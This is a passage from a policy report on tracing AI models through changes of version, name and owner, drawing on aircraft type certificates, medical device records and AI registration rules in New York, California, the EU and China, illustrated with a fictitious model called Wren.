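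A carmaker is also responsible for defects in a vehicle's original parts, whoever made them, which protects owners if a supplier fails. When the airbag manufacturer Takata went bankrupt in 2017, carmakers still had to replace its dangerous inflators. If the same rule applied in the pharmacy case, Fennick would have to repair DoseDesk even if Marlow had closed and nobody was maintaining Wren.

Medical device records also need to show changes of owner. Conceptus made the contraceptive implant Essure until Bayer bought the company in 2013, and St. Jude Medical, whose defibrillators were the subject of late injury reports, now belongs to Abbott, according to MedTech Dive. Someone who searches injury reports only under the new owner's name could miss the earlier ones. A device identifier in every report would help if the new owner kept the old identifier or recorded its replacement.

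### What an AI recall could copy

A hosted model's nearest equivalent to a physical unit is a single answer, so a provider would have to label each answer with the exact model version or record the version in a log that the customer can see. If DoseDesk had shown a version code under its reply, the customer's screenshot would have identified the February version of Wren without Marlow's help.

AI developers would also need a rule on when a change requires a new code. They could use two levels, as the unique device identifier (UDI) for medical devices does. OpenAI could keep the name "GPT-4o" through five updates, as long as each update got its own number. Letting the company decide when to change the name does less harm if the number changes with every release.

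The list of who received what is harder to copy, because it depends on how people get the model.

| How people use Wren | Who knows the users | Who makes the repair | How to measure completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through Marlow's servers | Marlow knows its direct customers, and they know theirs | Marlow | Check whether any requests still reach the old version |
| On a customer's own computers, under a paid licence | Marlow | Each customer | Count the customers that confirm they have replaced it |
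| From weights that anyone can download | Nobody | Each user who hears of the fault | No reliable way |

For the hosted version, Marlow can reach a completion rate close to 100% in an afternoon, which no carmaker can do with a mechanical part. But if the update introduces a new fault, every user gets that too, whereas a bad garage repair affects one car at a time. Marlow would also remove the original faulty version everywhere at once, so investigators could test it only if Marlow had kept a copy. And the update doesn't help people who have already acted on a dangerous answer.

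Downloaded weights present the opposite problem. Suppose a model-sharing site has counted 50,000 downloads of Wren, and 3,000 users say they have replaced it. The recall's completion rate can't be calculated from these counts, because one user may have downloaded the file twenty times and another may have shared a single download with a hundred colleagues. No state office registers the owners of model files, and a law creating one would affect many hobbyists and researchers to reach a few products that matter. Marlow could publish the hash of the faulty file, much as a drug company announces a batch number, so anyone who hears about the recall can check their copy. That check would miss compressed or fine-tuned copies, so their users would need to have kept a note of where the model came from.

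## How aircraft type certificates handle changes of design and owner

Aviation authorities keep a public record of each aircraft design, whereas a vehicle identification number or batch code identifies products that have left the factory. An authority approves a design by issuing a *type certificate*, which names a holder with continuing duties. The certificate keeps its number when the holder modifies the design, renames the aircraft or transfers the certificate to another company.

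### What a type certificate approves

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves designs under Part 21 of its regulations. According to eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, a type certificate includes the design, the operating limits, a data sheet and the safety regulations the design met. The design covers drawings, materials, manufacturing processes and compulsory maintenance limits. An applicant for an airliner's certificate must submit test reports and calculations, and must fly the aircraft for at least 150 hours to show that it is reliable, or 300 hours if it has a new type of turbine engine.

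The approval of a design is separate from the approval of any one aircraft.

| Document | What it covers | What investigators would ask after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design, in every approved model | Could other aircraft of this design have the same fault? |
| Production certificate | A company's system for building the design | Did the factory build some aircraft badly? |
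| Airworthiness certificate | One aircraft, with its own serial number | Did this aircraft match the design, and was it fit to fly? |

### Reading a data sheet

The data sheet is the public summary of a type certificate. The table lists the main entries for the Airbus A220, a small airliner, from the data sheet published by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026).

| Entry | What it records |
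|---|---|
| Certificate number | EASA.IM.A.570 |
| Holder | Airbus Canada Limited Partnership |
| Models | BD-500-1A10 and BD-500-1A11 |
| First approval | 17 December 2015 in Canada, 15 June 2016 in the EU |
| Safety standards | Amendment 12 of the EU's standards for large aeroplanes, plus special conditions for features such as lithium batteries |
| Limits | Weights, seats, crew and approved engines |
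| Sales names | A220-100 and A220-300, in the notes |
| Change record | 24 dated issues of the sheet |

The sheet also gives the wording for the certificate that accompanies each aircraft exported from Canada to the EU. The certificate states that the aircraft conforms to the design approved under EASA.IM.A.570, so each aircraft's papers identify its approved design.

The sheet's "Type Certificate Holder Record" section lists only the present holder. To find earlier holders, a reader has to go through the change record, where a transfer of the certificate appears in the same column as corrections to cargo weights.

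### How the C Series became the A220

The Canadian manufacturer Bombardier developed the aircraft as the C Series. Airport Technology reports that Airbus acquired a 50.1% stake in the programme in July 2018. The other dates below are when EASA revised the sheet.

| Date | Change | In EASA's change record? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | The certificate moves to C Series Aircraft Limited Partnership | Yes |
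| July 2018 | Airbus acquires its 50.1% stake | No |
| November 2018 | The CS100 and CS300 become the A220-100 and A220-300 | Yes |
| June 2019 | The holder becomes Airbus Canada Limited Partnership | Yes |

The January 2018 data sheet (EASA 2018) lists the old sales names and the old holder's name, but its certificate number, model codes and street address are the same as today's. Anyone comparing the two can therefore see that the CS300 and the A220-300 are the same design.

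There is no entry for July 2018, when Airbus acquired a stake in the business, because the certificate stayed with the same legal entity. A type certificate names the holder of the design but doesn't identify who controls that holder. Similarly, if Halden sold its shares in Marlow, the developer of Wren, a record of this kind for AI models wouldn't show the sale unless it also listed beneficial owners.

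The aircraft with model code BD-500-1A10 has certificate number A-236 in Canada and T00008NY in the United States. The shared model code connects the two records. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* on the aircraft lists the certificate number, model code and marketing name in separate columns, and gives the manufacturer as Airbus Canada, "Formerly Bombardier, Inc."

Safety orders also name past certificate holders. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a design, it issues an *airworthiness directive*, which operators must obey. In March 2025 it ordered A220 operators to add a procedure to the flight manual, because software that protects against large leaks of hot engine air was partly impaired. The title of the order, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Canada Limited Partnership* (2025), also names C Series Aircraft Limited Partnership and Bombardier as previous holders.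 A mechanic whose files still say "Bombardier" can therefore find the order by searching for that name. An incident database could copy this practice with almost no extra work.

### Transferring a certificate and its duties

A US holder can transfer a type certificate or license it to another company. Under eCFR's *Transferability*, the holder must first notify the FAA in writing, giving the certificate number, the recipient's name and address, and the expected date. An older version of the rule, which Pilotfriend's *Transferability* reproduces, let the holder notify the FAA up to 30 days after the transfer. The holder can transfer a certificate to a company under another country's authority only if the United States has a suitable agreement with that country.

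The US rule for transferring a type certificate requires notice but no proof that the new holder is competent. The EU allows a transfer only to a company that has shown it can carry out a holder's duties. A company formed the day before its bid, like the one that won the auction for Character.AI's platform, would struggle to show this.

The holder's main duties concern faults:

- **Reporting.** The FAA's rules list 13 kinds of occurrence, including fires, engine failures and the loss of more than one airspeed or altitude instrument. A holder must report a fault within 24 hours of determining that it caused one of these. The EU allows 72 hours from when the holder identifies a possible unsafe condition.
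- **Repair.** If an airworthiness directive requires a change to the design, the holder must propose one when the FAA asks. Once the FAA approves it, the holder must make the details available to every operator.

The US reporting deadline has a weakness, because the 24 hours start only when the certificate holder reaches a conclusion about a fault, however long that takes. After a sale, the repair duty falls on the current certificate holder, even for aircraft that a previous holder built, but the text of the US reporting rule covers only products that the holder itself manufactured.

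The duty to correct an aircraft design goes with its type certificate, whereas a company that buys another's assets can usually leave the seller's liabilities behind. An aircraft maker that wants to keep building the design needs the certificate or a licence to use it. The certificate doesn't settle compensation for past crashes.

### When a changed design needs a new certificate

eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* divides changes into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness, and the holder can make it under a procedure agreed with the FAA in advance. Every other change is major, and the applicant must show that the change and the areas it affects meet the safety rules.

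A design needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate substantially the whole aircraft again. Otherwise it can stay on the old certificate, however old that is, and the remaining issue is which edition of the safety standards applies. The default is the edition in force when the holder applies to make the change. An earlier edition is acceptable in three situations:

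1. The FAA finds that the change is not significant. It must consider earlier changes too, so a maker can't easily split one big change into ten small ones. A change is automatically significant if it alters the general configuration or invalidates assumptions behind the original approval.
2. The change does not affect the area in question.
3. Meeting the newer standard would add little to safety or would be impractical.

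Suppose a maker applies in 2026 to put larger engines on an aircraft approved in 1990. The engine mounts and the parts of the wing that carry the new loads must normally meet the 2026 standards, but the cabin doors can stay under the 1990 standards. If the maker argues that updating the cockpit's warning lights would be impractical, the FAA must decide whether it agrees.

Applicants could once generally choose between the standards in the old certificate and the current ones, under an earlier wording of the rule in the FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022). The FAA tightened the rule in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) because makers were producing fewer wholly new designs and changing old ones repeatedly. In 2012 it replaced the words "changed product" with "change and areas affected by the change". It explained in *Type Certification Procedures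 for Changed Products* (2013) that the new wording matched what it had done all along. The EU's tests for changed designs are almost the same as the American ones.

### The 737 MAX and its 1967 certificate

The FAA approved the first Boeing 737 on 15 December 1967. According to EASA (2025), that model's exits allowed for at most 124 passengers. The newest model, the 737-10, can carry 230. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* on the 737 lists both models under the same US data sheet, A16WE.

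Boeing had planned to replace the 737 with a new design. In 2011 it learned that American Airlines was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus, and it decided to fit new engines to the 737 instead. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites an analyst's estimate that changing the engines would cost about $3 billion, against $10 billion for a new aircraft. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending the 737's existing type certificate.

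The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to stalling. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

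Boeing and the FAA maintained that the aircraft had complied with the rules. The House committee's staff took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, since two aircraft of a compliant design had crashed in less than five months. According to FLYING, the staff also criticised the FAA for accepting Boeing's arguments against a modern crew-alerting system, which tells pilots what has failed and how urgent it is. Boeing had argued that adding one to the 737 would be impractical, which is the third exception above.

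A committee of outside experts appointed by the US Department of Transportation was less critical, finding that the certification process was not fundamentally flawed and that modified designs are not inherently less safe than new ones (Aviation Week, *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*). But it wanted the FAA to clarify its policy on amended certificates and, according to AIN (2020), recommended a systematic study of how pilots would cope with each safety-critical failure connected with a change. For the MAX, the rules had not required anyone to assess the operational risk of the whole aircraft.

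### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One section, reproduced by CustomsMobile, required the FAA to revise its procedures for amended airliner certificates. Applicants would have to submit a single document at the start, disclosing every new system and every planned change to an existing one that they knew of at the time. This addresses one of the problems with MCAS, which was that different FAA staff had received its details in pieces.

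Congress still allows a changed design to be certified by amending an existing type certificate. In August 2026 the FAA approved the 737-7 this way, as a derivative, according to Aerospace Testing International's *Boeing 737-7 certified for service* (2026). It approved the 737-10 in October, also by amendment. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, calls the 737-10 the first commercial aircraft certified under the law's full requirements, which include further safety assessments and evaluations of how crews use the aircraft.

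The 737-10 has an improved system for measuring the angle of the wing. Its approval set deadlines for the rest of the family. From October 2027, newly certificated 737s must have protection against false readings and a way for pilots to silence mistaken stall and overspeed warnings. Existing MAX aircraft must have both by October 2029. A shared certificate makes it easy to specify which older aircraft an order covers, but it doesn't update them automatically.

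### The case for amended certificates

A critic writing in Wings proposed letting a maker amend a certificate for 20 years, after which it would have to apply for a new one. Under that rule, Boeing could not have added the MAX to a certificate from 1967. But a study by Mitre, a non-profit research organisation, found that a time limit would bring "no clear safety benefit", according to Aviation Week's *FAA’s Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds*. Mitre saw more promise in applying newer rules to selected safety-critical areas of an old design.

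Defenders of amending an existing certificate can point to service history. Airlines had flown earlier 737s for five decades, exposing many faults that no test programme would find. A new design has faults of its own. Regulators grounded Boeing's entirely new 787 worldwide in January 2013 after two battery incidents, little more than a year after it entered service. Makers might also go on selling the old version for longer if every substantial improvement needed a new certificate.

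A new certificate might not have exposed the fault in MCAS either. The software was new, so it had to meet current standards in any case. The serious error was an assumption about how quickly pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction, and Boeing could have made the same assumption about a new aircraft.

Certifying the 737 MAX by amending the existing 737 certificate contributed indirectly to the crashes. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to fly the MAX without simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down anything unfamiliar. The old certificate also made it easier to keep the old cockpit alerts. This suggests that a certificate's age matters less than whether somebody has examined how the new parts work with the old ones.

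### When the holder disappears

A US type certificate stays in force until its holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it, or sets an end date. If the holder dissolves, the certificate does not expire and the aircraft can keep flying, but nobody is left to investigate failures or design a repair.

When a type certificate's holder is missing, the FAA can still issue airworthiness directives, but aircraft owners must work out how to comply themselves. They may make parts for their own aircraft or buy them from another company that has FAA approval to produce them. US law also lets the FAA release the holder's engineering data, without the holder's consent, to someone who wants to keep the aircraft airworthy. The certificate must normally have been inactive for at least three years, the FAA must have searched for the certificate's owner, and the release must improve safety. The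 FAA has the data to release only because applicants had to submit it while they were still in business.

The EU calls aircraft "orphans" if no type certificate holder is carrying out the holder's duties. These aircraft lose their normal certificates and can fly only under restricted ones, for which EASA sets the conditions. This is harder on owners of old aircraft than the American approach, but it makes the missing holder visible in each aircraft's papers.

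If Marlow published Wren's weights and then dissolved, Wren's users would be worse off than the owners of an orphaned aircraft. No authority would have the training records or test results, and no inspector would check whether users had acted on a warning.

### Which features AI could borrow

Aircraft designs are stable, a regulator approves them, and few companies make them. AI mostly lacks these three conditions, but several features of type certificates don't depend on them.

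| Feature | Needs a stable design? | Needs a regulator that approves designs? | Needs few makers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent number, separate from the sales name | No | No | No |
| A dated list of versions, names and holders | No | No | No |
| Notice before a transfer or licence | No | No | No |
| Safety notices that name earlier holders | No | No | No |
| A duty to report failures | No | No | No |
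| A competence test for new holders | No | Yes | Probably |
| Old standards for unaffected parts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approval before sale | Largely | Yes | Probably |

An AI developer can keep a dated list of versions even if it releases several a day, because its own software can record each release automatically. By comparison, EASA has issued a new A220 data sheet about once every five months. Checking whether a copy matches its approved design is also easier for AI than for aircraft, because comparing two hashes takes seconds, while inspecting an airliner takes days.

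The rule on unaffected parts is the hardest to copy for AI. Engineers can work out which parts of a wing will carry the load of a heavier engine, but if Marlow trains Wren further on legal documents, nobody can be sure that its answers about medicines are unaffected. The division into minor and major changes is also hard to apply to AI, because even one new line in a system prompt can change a model's behaviour in ways that matter. A rule for AI would have to rely on tests of behaviour before and after a change, not on how large the change looks.

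To approve a product before sale, a regulator needs standards to judge it by. When an aircraft has a feature that existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. A general-purpose AI model would need special conditions for nearly everything it does. An authority could perhaps write them for a few dozen leading models, but not for the hundreds of thousands on Hugging Face. Even the FAA doesn't do all its certification work itself. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) notes that Congress encouraged it to delegate certification tasks to manufacturers' employees.

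Aviation's records are also reliable because companies need them. Manufacturers need the type certificate, or a licence to use it, to build new aircraft to a certified design, and buyers normally need an airworthiness certificate to fly them, so an error in the holder's name soon causes someone problems. But Marlow can sell access to Wren without any certificate, so an outdated entry wouldn't harm its business unless a law, a customer or an insurer required a current one.

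## What AI laws already require developers to register

From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will bar a "large frontier developer" from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The requirement is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law. The statement covers the company and its owners, but not its models. California requires reports on models but keeps no register of developers. The EU plans to register certain uses of AI, and China gives public AI services filing numbers.

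### New York's disclosure statement

A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Marlow, the fictitious developer of Wren, would fall well short on its own, but the revenue of its parent, Halden Group, counts too. If Halden took in $600 million that year and Wren took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, Marlow would have to file.

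New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives the text of the section. The statement must contain:

- the developer's identity and all the names under which it does business
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York
- its owners above a certain size
- three contacts, for inquiries from the state.

Who must be named depends on whether the company is listed on a stock exchange. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, and everyone who held that much of the developer or its predecessors in the past five years. New York's list should therefore include people the usual 25% test would miss, such as the investor who held 21.6% of Marlow through a chain of companies.

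For a listed company the threshold rises to 50%, and few listed companies have an owner that large. If Halden floated its shares, an investor with 49% could be left out of the filing. That stake would probably still be disclosed elsewhere, because US securities rules already require most people who acquire more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to report it publicly. A bigger problem is that the section doesn't specify which threshold applies to a private subsidiary of a listed parent, which fits both descriptions. Google, for example, is a subsidiary of the listed company Alphabet.

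A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of a frontier model is transferred. The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The list must leave out the contacts, but it is unclear from the section whether the public will see the owners.

### What the statement leaves out

Section 1428 itself does not require a model's name, version number or hash, or any reference to past incidents. The sale of a frontier model triggers a new statement, but the statement doesn't have to identify the model, the buyer or the date of the sale. A developer could therefore sell a model and file a statement identical to its last one.

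The rule on names has a similar gap, because it covers only the names under which a developer currently "conducts business". A company that changed its name in December could file in January without mentioning the old one. A name change after filing is presumably a material change, so the state should then receive a second statement from the company. The two statements will help trace the company only if the state keeps the old one and links it to the new one.

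The state can fill these gaps without another law. Section 1428 lets the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, decide what else the statement must contain, and the Act's rulemaking power extends to further reporting after an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The article doesn't mention any regulation that adds to the statutory list, but the law firm Davis Polk has advised developers to watch for one.

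DIGIT will also receive reports of critical safety incidents, so its staff could match an incident to a developer's names and owners. Matching it to a model version will be harder, because neither the statement nor the four compulsory items in an incident report include the version. The incident reports are exempt from public disclosure, and DIGIT's annual summaries, due from 2028, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, according to Morrison Foerster.

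### When the buyer may not have to file

Selling a model could take it off New York's register. Suppose a company formed last week buys Wren's weights from Marlow, which then dissolves. The buyer had no revenue last year, so it isn't "large" unless it has high-revenue affiliates. It may not even be a frontier developer, because the Act reserves that term for those who have trained a frontier model.

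DIGIT could argue that the buyer is liable. The section's penalty clause applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure, which is broader than the clause that creates the duty to disclose. But the section doesn't define "large frontier model", and a court might well refuse to fine a company for not filing a statement that the duty clause didn't require it to file.

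A bill that two New York legislators introduced in late October would extend the Act to companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The aim is to reach well-funded developers that have not yet released a product. The new test would do little about cheap purchases, since a buyer that paid $30 million for a finished model in a bankruptcy sale would be below both the revenue and spending thresholds.

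### Penalties and staff

A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, and must also pay the fees it owes. A year of penalties would total $365,000, or about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. On its own, the penalty would hardly deter a developer that wanted to keep an owner's name secret.

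The attorney general can seek larger penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* includes a missing disclosure statement among the violations that can lead to these penalties. The ban on operating without a statement could matter more than either kind of fine, if a court were willing to enforce it. The Act gives private parties no right to sue, so an injured person can't use it directly.

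It is uncertain whether DIGIT will check what developers file. The governor announced DIGIT's first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general's new enforcement unit was still hiring in mid-November, six weeks before the registration deadline.

### California's reports on new models

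California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as New York's. It requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. New York copied this requirement, but California has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement.

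The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. A system card or model card (the technical description many developers publish with a new model) is enough if it includes all of this. The developer may redact trade secrets and some security information, but it must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

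A series of these reports could serve as a rough history of a developer's models. The release date and model name would usually distinguish one major release from another, but they would not distinguish smaller updates, such as those to GPT-4o, unless each one counted as a substantial modification.

Under SB 53, large developers have considerable say over when a changed model needs a new report. Each must publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how it makes that decision. A developer with a high threshold for "substantially modified" will publish fewer reports than one with a low threshold, even if they update their models equally often. SB 53 also has no equivalent of a medical device's production identifier, which would reveal the smaller updates.

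Davis Polk notes that the 10²⁶ threshold counts a model's original training together with any later fine-tuning. By that count alone, if Wren was already a frontier model, Fennick's pharmacy model would become one too after a few hours of extra training. But California defines a frontier *developer* as one that has itself used, or intends to use, computing power on that scale, so Fennick's few hours of training would not make it one. This spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it also allows a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model to be sold under a new name without any report connecting the two.

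Developers publish the reports on their own websites, so a report can disappear when its developer does. A regulator could prevent this cheaply by keeping a copy of each one.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that overrides either state's rules. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to oppose what he called the most onerous state AI laws, including through possible lawsuits. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York has gone ahead with registration.

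Congress has considered overriding state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft released in June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

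The House wording would probably cover New York's ban on developing a model without a disclosure statement. Its effect on the ban on deploying or operating one is less clear. If a company trains its models in Texas and sells them in Manhattan, whether it needs a statement could depend entirely on that second ban. New York's Act allows for federal rules in one respect. DIGIT may let developers satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, but Davis Polk pointed out that no such standard existed. This option doesn't extend to the disclosure statement.

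Companies can also challenge disclosure laws in court. xAI asked a federal court to block a different California law that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. The court refused, and the state has urged the appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A developer that objected to naming its owners might try a similar challenge. However, businesses have long had to give states their names and addresses, and a list of owners reveals much less commercially sensitive information than a description of training data.

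For now, each state keeps its own confidential files. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services and New York's go to a financial regulator, so a pattern across both sets of reports could go unnoticed. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange the reports through a platform financial regulators already use.

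### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act bases registration on the finished product. Articles 49 and 71 require providers to enter most systems intended for high-risk uses in an EU database before putting them on the market. The Act lists these uses, which include sorting job applications, scoring credit and marking exams. Public authorities that use such systems must register too. Anyone can search most of the database, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that only authorities can see. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

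An entry gives the provider's name and address, the system's trade name and any other reference needed to trace it, its purpose, a short account of how it works, and the countries where it is available. It must also show whether the system is still on the market or the provider has withdrawn or recalled it. The provider must keep the entry up to date.

The database has no fields for owners, earlier providers or the model inside the system. Two hiring tools built on the same version of Wren would have separate entries with nothing to connect them, unless both providers happened to mention Wren in their descriptions. The database also leaves out AI that is high-risk because it forms part of a product, such as a medical device, covered by other EU safety laws. If DoseDesk were high-risk for that reason, it would belong in the EU's separate medical-device database.

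Incident reports are better linked to the database, because the Commission's form includes a database number that authorities can use to find the registered provider without matching names. Members of the public can't use a database entry to find incident reports, because the public entry doesn't list incidents.

The high-risk rules for the listed uses do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products covered by other safety laws now start on 2 August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates of August 2025 for new models and August 2027 for those already on the market.

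### When a modifier becomes the provider

Besides rebranding, Article 25 lists two ways to become the provider of a high-risk system:

1. **A substantial modification.** Someone changes a high-risk system in a way that the provider's original assessment didn't plan for, and the change affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose.
2. **A new purpose.** Someone takes a system that was not high-risk and puts it to a high-risk use.

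Suppose a hospital buys DoseDesk, which Fennick sells for answering questions about medicine leaflets, and uses it to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Emergency triage is on the Act's high-risk list, so the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to register it. Fennick would normally have to help with documentation, unless it had clearly ruled out turning DoseDesk into a high-risk system. When a registered system changes provider in one of these ways, the new provider makes its own entry, which the Act doesn't require to mention the old one. Under the EU's product liability rules, the original maker can remain liable too.

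Different tests apply to general-purpose models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out how much that was, the threshold is a third of the amount at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose or, if the original posed systemic risk, a third of the amount at which it starts to treat a model as posing that risk.

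If training Wren took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁴. Fennick's further training on pharmacy leaflets might take 10²⁰ operations, 1/30,000 of the threshold, so Marlow would remain the only provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission expected that few modifications would exceed the threshold at first.

Cursor's coding models appear to have crossed this threshold easily. Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing power as training the Kimi base model did for Composer 2 (0.75 ÷ 0.25), and nearly six times as much for Composer 2.5 (0.85 ÷ 0.15). If Composer counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor is its provider and must document only its own changes.

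By contrast, the guidelines treat later training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so in principle all the updates to GPT-4o could count as one model. This avoids repeating assessments for every update, but an investigator needs to distinguish one update from another.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which most of the leading US developers signed in 2025, includes a form for the provider's legal name, the model's name and public versions, its release date, evidence of authenticity such as a hash, and the names of any models from which it was derived. With such a form, the AI Office could have learned on Composer's first day that it was derived from Kimi, but it would have had to ask, because the form stays in the developer's files until an authority requests it. The code encourages developers to consider publishing parts of the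 form, and the AI Act exempts many free and open models from keeping this documentation. The EU's only public list of models will cover those that pose systemic risk, whose providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold.

### China's filing numbers

China has required some companies to file their algorithms since March 2022. The duty covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. A provider must give the Cyberspace Administration of China its name, the type of algorithm, the service's field of use and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch. It receives a filing number, which it must display on its website or app.

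A provider must also report any change to the filed information within ten working days, and cancel the filing within twenty working days of closing the service. A provider that lies to obtain a filing can lose its filing number and, in serious cases, be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000).

Measures on generative AI added a safety assessment in August 2023 and applied the same rules on changes and cancellations. Officials keep a separate public list of these services, and a service generally can't launch to the public until it is on the list. By the end of 2024 the list had 302 services. Another 105 applications had gone through a simpler local registration, because they used a model that someone else had already filed.

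Those simpler registrations are particularly relevant to tracing harm. Since April 2024, an application that relies on a filed model has had to display the model's name and filing number prominently or on its product page. If DoseDesk operated in China, the pharmacy's customer could have learned that it relied on Wren without Fennick's help. Neither New York nor California has a similar requirement.

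However, the number doesn't identify the version. A generative AI filing number combines a place, a service or model name and a date. ByteDance's is "Beijing-YunQue-20230821", and YunQue was its model's name before the company renamed it Doubao. The number stayed the same after the renaming, as a persistent identifier should, but it still contains the old name and hasn't changed as ByteDance released several generations of models.

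Chinese officials use AI filings mainly to control what services may tell the public. A filing number is closer to a licence than to an entry in a product history, which is what an injured customer would need. A company doesn't have to make a generative AI filing for a model it uses only internally, even if the model makes decisions about people.

### The regimes against seven tests

The table covers what each regime requires in a filing, report or form. For general-purpose models under EU law, it uses the form in the voluntary code.

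| | New York: disclosure statement | California: transparency report | EU: high-risk database | EU: general-purpose model form | China: filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Yes | No; website and contact only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trading names | All current ones | No | The system's trade name | The model's names | The service's or model's name |
| Owners | 5% if private, 50% if listed | No | No | No | No |
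| Model version | No | Release date | No; may identify the system's version | Yes | No |
| Derived models | No | Only if the change triggers a new report | No | Names the parent model | Applications must name the filed model they use |
| Transfer of ownership | New statement, which need not name the model or buyer | No | Update to the entry, but no link to an earlier provider | No | Update if the filed company changes |
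| Incident link | No, but the same office receives incident reports | No; reports go to another office | Incident form asks for the database number | No | No |

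## What a registry of AI developers and models should record

Under the rules in New York, California, the EU and China, an investigator still could not look up a model's previous owners. Researchers have proposed dedicated registries of AI models since 2023, and several 2026 proposals would give AI systems permanent identifiers. Most of these proposals can handle a name change, but hardly any have a rule for what happens to an entry after a merger or sale.

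### Proposals for national registries

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes that each country register generative models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the model. The main purpose was to show governments who was building such models and whether anyone might break existing laws, such as export controls. The proposal doesn't cover new versions, new names, or what happens to an entry when the developer merges with another company or sells the model.

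*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2024) turns the idea of a registry into a detailed plan. A developer would have to file its legal name, any trade names or aliases, its business registration number and its contact details. It would also file the model family's name and, for each version, a unique name, the release date and whether the version was still on the market. The registry would give each registered model an identifier. Anyone could check whether a developer had registered a model, but only approved officials could see the rest.

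This plan handles names fairly well, since a search for an alias could lead to the legal entity. But it doesn't require dates for aliases, and it makes the developer's parent company and ownership structure optional. It has no field, compulsory or optional, for a model's previous holder. If Marlow, the fictitious developer of Wren, sold the model, the buyer could file its own name and number, and nothing in the entry would link the model to Marlow.

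McKernon and colleagues also wanted to spare developers paperwork. A developer could group its models into families and file full details only for the most capable version. A new version would need a full submission if it exceeded the previous best by 20% in size, computing power, training data or a dangerous capability. Otherwise the developer would report only the new version's name. A model released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

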